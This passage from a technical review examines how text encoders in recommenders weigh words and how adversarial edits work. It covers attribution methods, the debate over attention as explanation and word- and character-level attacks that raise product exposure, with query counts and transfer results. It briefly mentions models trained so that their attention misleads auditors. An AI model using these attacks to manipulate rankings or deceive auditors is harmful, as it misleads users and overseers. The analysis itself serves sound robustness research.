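The row for synonyms comes closest to a test of stylistic edits. Synonyms fooled pretrained BERT 6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the strongest attack. The strongest attack could draw on the whole vocabulary and had many more chances to succeed, so this gap may not mean that BERT is more sensitive to meaning than to style. Synonyms fooled the LSTM about a third as often as the strongest attack did. The ratio is similar for BERT without pre-training (about 0.28) but only 0.12 for pretrained BERT. These ratios are imprecise because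 they come from only 100 reviews, but they suggest that pre-training contributes more to BERT's tolerance of synonyms than self-attention does.

The edits in the last row were not reliably stylistic either, as some had evidently changed or obscured the meaning for human readers. When people judged the altered reviews that had fooled BERT, only 68.8 per cent of their answers matched the original label. For the reviews that had fooled the LSTM, the figure was 52.1 per cent.

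An edit can change a model's output by shifting the attention weights or by changing the word vectors, as one example from the study shows. Replacing a single word in "I truly enjoyed my visit here" changed the verdicts of both models. In the LSTM, which has an attention layer on top, the largest weight dropped from 0.528 to 0.309. In BERT, where "jammed" replaced "enjoyed", no weight moved by more than about 0.01. An edit can therefore change the output even when attention stays almost the same, in this case apparently because the new word had a different vector.

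Hsieh and colleagues also tested how typos, which this report counts as changes of style, affect German-to-English translation. They put one common typo into each sentence and measured BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation. The LSTM's score fell by almost half, from 25.1 to 13.4. The score of a Transformer, a network built on self-attention, fell by about a quarter, from 34.9 to 26.0.

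They support their findings with a theoretical explanation that applies to small perturbations. Any such explanation must restrict the inputs, because Kim and colleagues' theorem rules out a uniform guarantee for all inputs. *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention* (2024) gives another reason for caution. Its method, HackAttend, leaves the words alone and changes the attention scores inside pretrained language models. Changing about 1 per cent of the scores very often caused errors. A seller can influence the scores only through the text, so this result doesn't measure the risk from edited listings. It does show that the attention mechanism itself has weak points, and a rewording could cause errors if it happened to shift the right few scores.

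## Measuring which words an encoder relies on

A researcher who wants to know which words drive a headline's score can look at the attention weights, delete words one at a time, calculate gradients, or use integrated gradients, a refinement of gradients that takes more computation. These methods often give different results, even for "Coffee may protect heart", the invented headline from the previous section, for which every number is known.

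### Four measures of one headline

The encoder already calculates attention weights, so using them to measure which words it relies on takes no extra computation. But a word's effect also depends on its word score (how well it suits the reader), so a high weight doesn't guarantee a large effect. "Coffee" and "heart" both have a weight of 0.40, but their effects can differ if their word scores differ.

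Deletion compares the headline's score $s$ with the score $s_{-j}$ of the same headline without word $j$:

$$D_j = s - s_{-j}$$

Deleting "Coffee" lowers the score by 0.167, but deleting "heart" lowers it by only 0.034. The softmax function shares a deleted word's weight among the words that remain. When "heart" goes, two-thirds of its weight passes to "Coffee", which suits this reader even better. As long as the encoder has no self-attention layer, the effect follows directly from the weight and the word score:

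$$D_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{1 - \alpha_j}\,(u \cdot h_j - s)$$

With self-attention, deleting a word also changes the vectors of the other words, so the researcher has to run the encoder again on the shortened text. Testing every word takes one run per word plus one for the original text, or 11 runs for a ten-word headline and more than 700 for a typical article body. Deletion works without access to the recommender's parameters, so it is useful to attackers as well as researchers.

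The usual failure of deleting one word at a time is that it misses words that can stand in for each other. Deleting "Coffee" and "heart" together lowers the score by 0.602, three times the sum of their separate effects. The effect of deleting a word can also be a poor predictor of the effect of replacing it. Swapping "heart" for another organ lowered the score by 0.280 in the previous section, because the new word kept the weight that deletion would have shifted to "Coffee".

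A gradient describes how fast the score changes as a word's vector changes. Multiplying it by the vector $e_j$ gives one number per word:

$$G_j = e_j \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial e_j}$$

If $G_j$ is 0.6, lengthening the word's vector by 1 per cent raises the score by about 0.006. One forward and one backward pass through the encoder give $G_j$ for every word, but the calculation requires access to the encoder's parameters.

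Gradients understate a word's influence when the score has levelled off. Suppose the headline gains an exclamation mark with a word score of 0 and a logit of 12. The mark takes more than 99.9 per cent of the attention weight and pushes the score almost to 0. Making the mark's vector slightly longer or shorter would hardly change the score, so its gradient value is only about −0.001, although deleting the mark would raise the score by 0.748.

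Integrated gradients address this by averaging the gradient over a path. The path starts at an uninformative reference text with vectors $r_j$, such as a row of blanks, and ends at the real text:

$$I_j = (e_j - r_j) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial e_j}\bigg|_{\,r + t(e - r)} dt$$

The values for all the words add up to the difference between the real text's score and the reference's score, which none of the other three methods guarantees. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with an average over dozens or thousands of points, each requiring its own forward and backward pass. The result also depends on the reference, and there is no single correct choice.

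The table compares the four measures. The last two columns use four zero vectors as the reference and assume that each word's logit grows in proportion to its vector, which simplifies the real formula.

| Word | Attention weight | Deletion | Gradient times vector | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.399 | 0.167 | 0.600 | 0.445 |
| may | 0.054 | −0.043 | 0 | 0 |
| protect | 0.147 | −0.094 | −0.051 | −0.003 |
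| heart | 0.399 | 0.034 | 0.361 | 0.307 |

All the measures except attention rank "Coffee" above "heart". But by absolute value, deletion also ranks "protect" above "heart", because removing "protect" frees weight for two words that suit the reader much better. "May" gets 0 from integrated gradients because that method's reference has a blank in the word's place, and in this example "may" already behaves exactly like a blank. Deletion gives it −0.043 because it closes the gap instead of leaving a blank.

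These values are all for one reader, but for a promotion attack, a word's effect across many readers matters more. Because the score is a dot product, the average effect of deleting a word over all readers equals the effect for a reader with the average user vector. A word that strongly affects the scores for a few readers may therefore contribute little to promotion.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

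Researchers often present attention weights as an explanation of a model's output, usually in a heat map that colours the words with the highest weights. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set out two conditions for this use. The weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different output. They tested both conditions mainly on LSTMs with an attention layer on top, using tasks that included classifying reviews, news and medical records.

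To test agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by deletion, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. On long film reviews, tau between attention and gradients was 0.37, so they agreed on about 68 per cent of pairs. On newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, it was only about 0.1. Attention agreed slightly less with deletion on the film reviews, with a tau of about 0.3. Gradients and deletion generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

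Attention agreed much better with gradients when Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, with tau rising to about 0.65 on both the film reviews and the newsgroup posts. They suspect that the LSTM lowers agreement by mixing information from the whole text into every word's vector, so that a weight on the vector for "waste" no longer applies to that word alone.

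Part of the improvement probably comes from how the comparison is set up. They compute gradients with the attention weights held fixed, and in the simple encoder such a gradient is roughly the attention weight multiplied by the size of the word score. The deletion formula above also contains the attention weight, so some agreement is inevitable when the encoder doesn't mix words.

For the second condition, they kept the trained model's word vectors and changed only the attention weights. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. They then searched, for each text, for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. The difference between the two sets of weights was often close to the maximum possible. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative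 weights emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 with both sets.

The weighted-average formula shows how this can happen. Moving weight from one word to another changes the score only if their word scores differ, and those scores are similar when the network spreads information about a review's label across many of its word vectors. A classifier's output also flattens out near 0 and 1, so small changes in the score barely affect it. A recommender sorts items by their raw scores, so a change too small to affect a classifier could still reorder a list. Alternative weights may therefore be harder to find for ranking than they were in these experiments.

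Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether the weights show which inputs matter to the attention layer itself, ignoring what earlier layers had done to the words. They set one or more weights to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1, which is the same operation as deleting a word from the four-word headline. They applied this method to models that sorted questions by topic or predicted the star ratings of reviews.

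Removing the input with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a randomly chosen one. But it usually left the model's decision unchanged, so Serrano and Smith went on to remove inputs in order of importance until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the ranking by attention with a random ranking, a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and a ranking by the product of that gradient and the weight. (If the output were a simple score like the recommender's, this gradient would be the word score.)

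Attention often beat the random ranking but lost to gradients. In every model whose encoder gave words or sentences context, the texts on which gradients flipped the decision with fewer removals outnumbered those on which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Models without such an encoder needed far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. Results for models that gave each word context only from its close neighbours were between these two. This pattern supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixing. It also suggests that attention weights should be a better guide to which words matter in NAML, with its three-word window, than in NRMS, although neither study tested a recommender.

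Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about weak agreement but disputed the experiments with alternative weights. A trained model calculates its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Choosing new weights by hand for each text breaks that connection, and a text of 179 words offers 179 weights to adjust to keep a single output number unchanged. They also argued that attention can provide an explanation without being the only one.

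They first checked whether the tasks needed attention. Giving every word the same weight reduced F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, from 0.964 to 0.960 on separating business news from world news, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the newsgroup posts. They concluded that these two datasets were poor tests, because alternative weights can hardly do harm when the model doesn't need attention. The drop was larger on recognising diabetes from hospital records, from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary with the starting point alone. The weights were stable on single sentences from film reviews but varied considerably on records of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights found for those records less surprising.

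Next, they trained a single complete model, the adversary, to reproduce the original's outputs while attending to different words. This worked, though the adversary's weights differed less from the original's than the weights Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately. On long film reviews, the adversary's F1 was 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. The two sets of weights differed by 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69.

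Finally, they tested whether the weights would help another model. They gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word separately, and trained it on the same task. The table gives the network's F1 score with weights from four sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Type of anaemia | Film review sentences | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
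| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every task, so they contain information about which words are useful. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. On the anaemia task they were as good as the original weights, perhaps because most cases can be decided from a few words and the adversary couldn't move its weights far from those words.

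Later work criticized both sides. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that the adversary had to copy the original's mistakes as well as its correct answers, which limits how different it could become. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) points out that the model would never produce the altered weights in either Jain and Wallace's or Serrano and Smith's experiments. It instead trains models whose actual weights can mislead an auditor. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tries to extend Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but doesn't get substantially different weights. How easily a model's attention can be replaced therefore seems to depend on the task.

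Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. Anyone studying edits needs a faithful explanation, specifically one that shows how much the score would change if the text were different. The weak agreement between attention weights and the effects of deleting words is a serious problem for that purpose, and Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of Jain and Wallace's case convincing. Attention weights can suggest which words to test, but measuring their effect still requires running the encoder on the edited text.

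### High weights and short vectors in BERT

Deep encoders add another complication because they give many of their highest weights to tokens with almost no content. BERT inserts a marker at the start of a text and a separator after each passage, and these markers, full stops and commas all receive very large weights. Someone reading a heat map of the weights might conclude that BERT relies mainly on punctuation.

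Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explain why this conclusion is wrong. An attention head multiplies each weight by a transformed version of the token's vector before adding everything up. If $f(x_j)$ is the transformed vector, the size of a token's contribution is

$$\|\alpha_j f(x_j)\| = \alpha_j\, \|f(x_j)\|$$

where the double bars denote length. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.3, less than a token with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2, which contributes 0.4.

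They measured attention weights and vector lengths in the standard small version of BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The markers, as well as full stops and commas, had large weights but generally made small contributions. For separator markers, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the vector tended to be shorter where the weight was higher. The correlation was −0.25 for full stops and commas and close to zero (−0.06) for ordinary tokens. Their results support an earlier proposal that a head puts its weight on a separator when there is no useful information to collect. The weights have to add up to 1, so a head can't give every token zero weight, but it can put its weight on a vector that adds almost nothing.

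BERT also reduces the influence of common words, whose transformed vectors tend to be shorter. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent and found a correlation of 0.75 between a word's rank and the length of its transformed vector. The correlation between rank and attention weight was only 0.06, so a heat map of the weights would show almost none of this effect.

This modestly supports Zhao and colleagues' conjecture that self-attention makes encoders less sensitive to style. Changing a comma or a common function word is often a stylistic edit, and pretrained BERT draws little from such tokens. But the effect tracks a word's frequency rather than its meaning. The common word "not" can reverse a claim, while an uncommon, sensational adjective may change only the tone. BERT also learned these lengths from general text, and training on clicks could alter them.

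Vector length is also an incomplete measure of importance. A long vector at right angles to the user vector adds nothing to that reader's score, and long vectors in opposite directions cancel. The analysis also covers one layer at a time, while an edit's effect passes through all twelve. Length is a useful correction to the raw weights, but finding an edit's effect on a ranking still requires measuring the change in the score.

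### Evidence from sentence encoders and news recommenders

Integrated gradients need some adaptation for a recommender that compares two texts, such as a new headline and an article that the reader clicked earlier. The importance of a word in one text then depends on the words in the other. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, developed a version for models that encode two texts with the same encoder and multiply the resulting vectors. With inputs $a$ and $b$ and reference inputs $r_a$ and $r_b$, it gives each pair of features the value

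$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i\, (J_a^\top J_b)_{ij}\, (b - r_b)_j$$

where each matrix $J$ contains the encoder's average sensitivity to its inputs along the path from the reference to the real text. Adding up the features that belong to each token gives a table of token pairs, and the whole table adds up to the similarity score.

This exactness requires changes to the model. The reference has to score zero against every text, so the method shifts all the vectors, replaces cosine similarity with a plain dot product, and retrains the model. In the best model, the correlation with human similarity judgements fell from 87.6 to 85.9 out of 100. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, describes a later approximation that works on unmodified encoders and correlates well enough with the exact version to be useful.

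The calculation can also be slow. For the ninth layer of Möller and colleagues' best model, 50 steps along the path reduced the error to about 0.005. The seventh layer needed 1,000 steps for an error of 0.002, and for shallower layers the values had not begun to converge after 2,500 steps. The detailed results therefore describe the vectors inside the network. These vectors already mix information from several words, although Möller and colleagues argue that each one still corresponds to its token in context.

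They found that these encoders concentrate on nouns and verbs. In 1,000 test pairs, the top 5 per cent of token pairs added up to 77 per cent of the similarity score on average. The standard deviation was 133 percentage points, because large positive and negative values can cancel. To reproduce the scores reliably, with a standard deviation below 5 per cent, they had to include at least 78 per cent of the token pairs. A short list of salient words can therefore look like a good summary on average but be badly wrong about a particular text.

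The encoders' greater reliance on nouns and verbs fits the idea that encoders respond to what a text is about. But Möller and colleagues trained their encoders to match human judgements of similarity in meaning, which is a different objective from that of a recommender trained on clicks. Part of speech also doesn't distinguish changes of meaning from changes of style, since "help" and "benefit" are both verbs and swapping them in the coffee headline changes only the wording.

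For news recommenders, some of the evidence concerns parts of an article instead of words. One example is the average weights that NAML gives to the category, body and title, which require the same cautions as weights on words. *NPA* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which presents a news recommender with personalised attention, illustrates the idea with two users and marks the words that interest each one. The example explains why a recommender might weight the same headline differently for different people, but it doesn't measure what a trained recommender uses.

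Möller and Padó (2025), in *Explaining Neural News Recommendation with Attributions onto Reading Histories*, measure which words the encoder relies on, at least in the reader's history. Their news recommender can trace each recommendation back to articles and words in that history, and its click predictions remain among the best. Many recommendations rested on relevant content in the history, but others had no reasonable support in it and came from a spurious bias in the user vectors. The history also failed to explain a substantial number of real clicks, and readers skipped many articles even though their history would have explained a click.

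The bias could matter for promotion attacks. If many user vectors share the same irrelevant component, averaging them preserves that component while partly cancelling out individual interests. A word whose vector points in the same direction would then raise an article's score for many readers, regardless of their interests. Möller and Padó traced recommendations to reading histories and not to the words of the recommended headline, so their findings don't show whether such words exist or whether they are words of substance or of style.

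### Shuffling the text vectors

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Is Serving-Time Language-Model Inference Necessary for Recommendation?*, ran a cruder experiment to test whether a recommender uses its text at all. Their product recommender adds up three scores for each item. One is based on the order of the user's past purchases, one on which items the same people tend to buy, and one on text. For the text score, a frozen encoder turns each item's title, brand, categories and description into a vector, which the system compares with the vectors of the user's past items. A small component called a gate sets the weight of each score for each user.

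Researchers randomly reassigned the text vectors among the items, so that a shampoo might get the vector of a lipstick. This kept the same set of vectors but broke the link between each item and its text. They repeated this ten times, refitting the gate each time, and measured recall at 10, the share of users whose next item appears in their top ten recommendations. Recall fell by an average of 15.7 per cent on beauty products, 17.8 per cent on toys and 15.9 per cent on sports products. These are relative falls, so a recall of 0.100 on beauty products would drop to about 0.084.

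The falls probably overstate how much the correct text contributes. In separate runs, recall without the text score was about 9, 14 and 10 per cent lower than the full system's on the three datasets. Wrong text therefore seems to have been worse than no text, even though the gate gave it less weight after refitting. One likely reason is that the gate's softmax function can reduce a weight but never make it exactly zero. The comparison is rough because it combines different training runs, and the shuffling test used only one trained version of the component that models purchase order.

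The test is also very different from what a seller can do, because shuffling changes the text of every item at once, including those in each user's history, while a seller changes one listing. Shuffling moves whole vectors, so an item receives another product's brand, category, claims and writing style together. The fall in recall therefore measures how much this system depends on text, but it can't be divided among particular words or between meaning and style.

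## Attacks that change a few characters or words

Several attacks begin with the deletion test from the previous section, which shows the attacker which words affect the victim's output most. The attacker can then misspell those words, split them with punctuation or replace them, and keep the edits that help. Zhang and colleagues increased products' exposure several-fold by changing about three words in each title. Wang, Gao and colleagues (*ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, 2025) tried one of the same attacks on other recommenders and found it almost useless. Much of the difference probably comes from how much feedback each attack received from the victim.

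### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (2020) introduced a software library for testing language models, in which every attack has four parts. A goal function measures how well a text achieves the attacker's goal. A transformation generates candidate edits, constraints rule out candidates that stray too far from the original, and a search method selects which candidates to try.

Most of these attacks were first aimed at classifiers, where the goal is a wrong label. A recommender has no wrong label to aim for, so Zhang and colleagues look for the title $t'$ that maximises the victim's average output over a group of users $U'$:

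$$\max_{t'} \; \frac{1}{|U'|} \sum_{u \in U'} f(u, t')$$

For RecFormer, they measure this output as exposure and count an attack as successful if exposure rises by more than 0.05.

*Searching for a Search Method* (2020) defines the search space as all the texts that the transformation can produce and the constraints allow. This space is usually too large to search completely. With 50 substitutes for each word, a six-word title has about 17.6 billion versions. A greedy search ranks the words by importance, tries the substitutes for the most important word, keeps the best one and moves on to the next word in the ranking. This takes at most about 300 trials for the same title.

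In the invented headline "Coffee may protect heart", a greedy search would start with "protect", because deleting it raises the score the most. Suppose the attacker misspells it, and the encoder gives the misspelling a logit of 0 and a word score of 0. More attention weight then goes to "Coffee" and "heart", so the headline's score rises from 0.748 to 0.793 even though the misspelling adds nothing the reader likes.

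### Typos, punctuation and substitutes

Zhang and colleagues adapted four existing attacks. DeepWordBug introduces typos, and PuncAttack inserts punctuation marks. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, and BERT-Attack replaces them with words that BERT predicts would fit the context. In one of their examples, all four attacks changed the same word in the title of a toy, "Little People Surprise Sounds Fun Park".

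| Attack | "People" became | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | People | 0.0111 |
| DeepWordBug | ePople | 0.0701 |
| PuncAttack | P-eople | 0.0496 |
| TextFooler | Inhabitants | 0.0702 |
| BERT-Attack | joe | 0.0326 |

The typo worked as well as the supposed synonym. This suggests that removing "People" from the encoder's input mattered more than what replaced it, although a single example can't establish that.

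Typos and stray punctuation count as stylistic edits only if the original word stays readable, and some typos are harder to read than "ePople". In an example from *GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2027), a study of how to detect these attacks, DeepWordBug turned "Size" into "SCze".

TextFooler has the most elaborate checks on meaning. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) introduced it as an attack on classifiers. TextFooler deletes each word in turn to measure its importance and skips common words such as "the". For each remaining word, it finds up to 50 near neighbours in word vectors designed to place synonyms close together. It discards those with a different part of speech, then uses a separate sentence encoder to discard those that change the sentence too much. If any of the candidates left change the classifier's prediction, TextFooler chooses the one that keeps the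 sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise, it substitutes the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on long film reviews from 90.9 to 13.6 per cent by changing 6.1 per cent of the words. On news items averaging 43 words, it reduced accuracy from 94.2 to 12.5 per cent, but had to change 22 per cent of the words.

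The checks don't reliably preserve meaning. Yang and colleagues reproduce the title of an electric guitar in which TextFooler changed "Full Size" to "Full Waist". In an example from Zhang and colleagues, it changed a children's "Smart Tablet" to a "Canny Table", and exposure rose from 0.0076 to 0.0768. These substitutes have the right part of speech, and the rest of the title stays much the same, which probably helps them pass. Zhang and colleagues also loosened one of the checks, lowering the required similarity between a word and its substitute from 0.7 in the original attack to 0.6. Other substitutions do preserve meaning, such as changing "Nutrition" to "Nourishment" in the title of a hair conditioner, which raised its exposure from 0.0321 to 0.1438.

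BERT-Attack gives a weaker guarantee that meaning is preserved, because a substitute word can fit a sentence and still change what it means. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) gives the example "I like the cat". If the last word is hidden from BERT, "dog" fits just as well. The attack therefore leaves the original word in place when it uses BERT to generate substitutes. BERT still doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so the original attack filters out antonyms for some tasks. Zhang and colleagues list no such filter in their settings.

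In four of the six worked examples, BERT-Attack replaced a content word with a function word such as "with" or "a". In one title, it replaced "Polypropylene", the material of a training knife, with "a". This is close to deleting the word, and it is a semantic edit because the title no longer states the material. Other attacks have this problem too. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports fewer grammatical errors than TextFooler but acknowledges that some of its own candidate replacements are not synonyms.

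### Results on four recommenders

Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on beauty products, toys and sports products from the Amazon review data. In each category they randomly chose 10 per cent of the items as targets, which is about 1,836 of the 18,357 sports products. They also tried two simpler methods that don't use the recommender under attack. In one, a chatbot rewrites the title to make it more attractive, and in the other, the attacker adds a few words of praise to the end.

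The table gives average exposure on RecFormer, which was not fine-tuned on these categories. Similarity is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the old and new titles, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

| Change to the title | Exposure, sports | Exposure, beauty | Exposure, toys | Queries per title, sports | Similarity, sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00282 | 0.00458 | 0.00439 | None | 1.000 |
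| Chatbot rewrite | 0.00293 | 0.00583 | 0.00547 | None | 0.794 |
| Added praise | 0.00242 | 0.00389 | 0.00439 | None | 0.896 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.01488 | 0.02134 | 0.01595 | 38.6 | 0.702 |
| PuncAttack | 0.01138 | 0.01654 | 0.01241 | 52.6 | 0.857 |
| TextFooler | 0.01547 | 0.02844 | 0.02232 | 87.5 | 0.758 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.01371 | 0.02705 | 0.01384 | 141.7 | 0.850 |

TextFooler had the largest effect in every category. On sports products, it multiplied exposure by about 5.5 while changing an average of 3.4 words per title. But the average gain was 0.0127, so if no title lost exposure, at most about a quarter of the attacks can have reached the success threshold of 0.05.

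Zhang and colleagues state that even the two simpler methods can increase exposure somewhat. Their figures support this for the chatbot rewrite, but not for added praise, which lowered exposure in two categories and left it unchanged in the third. The formula for an added word predicts this drop if words of praise have low word scores.

The similarity scores are a poor measure of whether an edit preserved the meaning. DeepWordBug has the lowest score, although most readers can still understand a word with a typo in it. BERT-Attack sometimes removes words that describe the product, yet its score is one of the highest.

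The other three victim models are P5, TALLRec and CoLLM. P5 handles several recommendation tasks by turning each one into a text prompt. TALLRec and CoLLM both prompt a language model with the same kind of yes-or-no question, but CoLLM adds learned vectors for the user and the item. Zhang and colleagues couldn't rank the whole catalogue with these systems, so they measured the average predicted probability that a user would interact with the item. The next table shows this probability before and after TextFooler.

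| Victim | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5 | 0.351 to 0.428 | 0.082 to 0.250 | 0.261 to 0.525 |
| TALLRec | 0.040 to 0.109 | 0.057 to 0.172 | 0.555 to 0.710 |
| CoLLM | 0.578 to 0.656 | 0.225 to 0.387 | 0.384 to 0.576 |

The CoLLM figures come from a comparison with fake-user attacks. The main CoLLM table has the same numbers as the P5 table, which looks like a copying error, since the unedited values differ from those given for CoLLM elsewhere in the study. A higher probability also doesn't show how far an item rose in the ranking, because that depends on the other items' scores.

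Across the four victims, DeepWordBug needed an average of 22 to 49 queries per title, PuncAttack 23 to 73, TextFooler 46 to 116, and BERT-Attack 67 to 215. Each query measures the average result for a random 10 per cent of users, which is about 3,560 people for sports products. An outsider would therefore have to check thousands of other people's lists for the product after every trial edit. With 87.5 queries, that comes to more than 300,000 lists for one title. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that querying a large commercial recommender this often would be difficult.

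### Why these results don't rank meaning above style

The four attacks on RecFormer searched for edits that raised the model's output, while the chatbot's titles and the titles with added praise were made without any feedback from the model. The comparison therefore can't show that the encoder responds to content words and ignores promotional style.

Searching through many edits for the best one has a large effect even when the edits are useless on average. Suppose rewrites change a score by random amounts that follow a bell curve centred on zero. A single random rewrite gains nothing on average, but the best of 40 will be about 2.2 standard deviations above zero. A greedy search can gain still more by building each edit on the last successful one. If Zhang and colleagues had generated 40 chatbot rewrites of each title and kept the one with the highest exposure, the rewrites might have done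 much better.

The searched attacks differ much less in effect, and some of them make stylistic edits. On sports products, DeepWordBug's typos achieved 95 per cent of TextFooler's gain with fewer than half the queries. They achieved 70 per cent on beauty products and 64 per cent on toys. PuncAttack achieved between 45 and 68 per cent of TextFooler's gain. RecFormer is therefore sensitive to at least some changes that a reader would hardly notice.

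Zhang and colleagues also attacked a fine-tuned RecFormer on news articles from the smaller version of MIND, with somewhat different results. Unedited articles had an exposure of 0.00723. TextFooler raised this to 0.04561 and BERT-Attack to 0.04178, but DeepWordBug and PuncAttack only reached about 0.027. Replacing words therefore increased exposure by around twice as much as typos or punctuation changes did. This could mean that the recommender is more sensitive to meaning in news, but the word attacks also used more queries (over 100 per article, compared with 40 for DeepWordBug and 60 for PuncAttack). TextFooler is also supposed to choose synonyms, which would make its edits stylistic too. Without human judgements of each edit, the size of its effect can't be attributed to changes of meaning.

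A fairer test would use the same number of queries and changed words for both kinds of edit. Human readers would sort the edits by whether they preserved the original claim, and the researchers would compare the gains from each kind.

### Fine-tuning and transfer

Zhang and colleagues conclude that RecFormer becomes more resistant to attack after fine-tuning, which is further training on each category's purchase records. TextFooler's relative gain fell from 448 to 312 per cent on sports products, and by similar proportions on beauty products and toys. But on toys, BERT-Attack and PuncAttack gained about as much as before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also say that attacks on the fine-tuned model need more queries, but the increase was often small, and BERT-Attack needed slightly fewer on toys.

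Fine-tuning didn't consistently reduce sensitivity to style more than sensitivity to word choice. On sports products, the relative gain from stylistic edits fell by about half for DeepWordBug but by only 15 per cent for PuncAttack. The gain from changing word choice fell by less than a third for TextFooler and by about 15 per cent for BERT-Attack.

An attacker who can't query the target recommender might develop an edit against a different one and hope that it also works on the target. Zhang and colleagues tested this with TextFooler on RecFormer, TALLRec and CoLLM. TALLRec and CoLLM are both built on the language model LLaMA, and edits developed on either one also helped the attack on the other in all three categories. For example, edits developed on CoLLM raised TALLRec's average probability for beauty products from 0.159 to 0.211.

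RecFormer has a different backbone, Longformer, and no edits transferred between it and the other two models. In all 12 comparisons, the edited titles got less exposure than the originals. For example, titles edited to raise exposure on TALLRec lowered the exposure of sports products on RecFormer from 0.00198 to 0.00086.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that edits transfer only between recommenders with the same backbone. But they tested only one such pair, and those two systems also use nearly the same prompt, so the backbone or the prompt could explain the transfer. Still, the failures to transfer suggest that the search finds quirks of the model it attacks. If the edits worked by making products more relevant to people's interests, at least some of the benefit should carry over to RecFormer.

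Transfer between tasks was easier. When Zhang and colleagues took titles edited for one of P5's recommendation tasks and used them in another, the predicted probabilities rose modestly. With TextFooler, they rose from 0.429 to 0.451 on sports products and from 0.377 to 0.417 on toys.

### A conflicting result

Wang and colleagues tested TextFooler and TextBugger, another attack that makes small changes to words and characters, on beauty products. They attacked MoRec and UniSRec, which represent items by vectors computed from text instead of learned vectors for item numbers. After the attacks, the hit ratio at 50, which is essentially the same as Zhang and colleagues' exposure, was no higher than 0.1 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that such small edits don't have much effect on a recommender's encoder, and they propose an attack that rewrites the whole text.

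One possible reason for the conflict is the choice of targets. Zhang and colleagues chose items at random, so the targets started with about average exposure (0.0028 for sports products, where 50 places per list and 18,357 products give an average of 0.0027). Wang and colleagues chose items that had almost no chance of being recommended. Low popularity alone doesn't protect an item, because Zhang and colleagues also attacked the 150 least popular items in each category, and TextFooler raised their exposure by 0.005 to 0.015. But an item with few buyers can still appear in many lists if the recommender scores its text highly.

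A very low starting rank also makes it harder to search for effective edits. If an item sits near position 5,000 for every user, most edits leave its exposure at zero, even those that move it up by a thousand places. An attacker who sees only exposure can't tell which edits moved the item up.

The studies could agree more than their relative gains suggest. If an item started with a hit ratio of 0.0001 and rose by the same proportion as Zhang and colleagues' sports products, it would reach 0.00055, still below Wang and colleagues' ceiling of 0.001. This would be a failure for the seller, because the average product in Wang and colleagues' beauty data has a hit ratio of about 0.0054, roughly ten times as high.

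Differences between the attacked systems explain only part of the conflict. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues also tested RecFormer, which Zhang and colleagues had attacked very successfully. On beauty products, TextFooler reached a hit ratio of 0.0012 on RecFormer and 0.0004 on MoRec. RecFormer appears more vulnerable, but the attack achieved very little on either system.

Feedback from the recommender is the best-supported explanation. Wang and colleagues' main comparison includes a version of Zhang and colleagues' method, called TextRec-Attack, which changes words greedily, checks the results and keeps the texts that do well. Its hit ratios were about 4 to 25 times as high as TextFooler's across all four recommenders attacked and all three product categories. On RecFormer, for beauty products, it reached 0.0294, about 25 times TextFooler's figure. Wang and colleagues describe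 TextFooler as replacing important words with synonyms and don't mention any feedback from the recommender.

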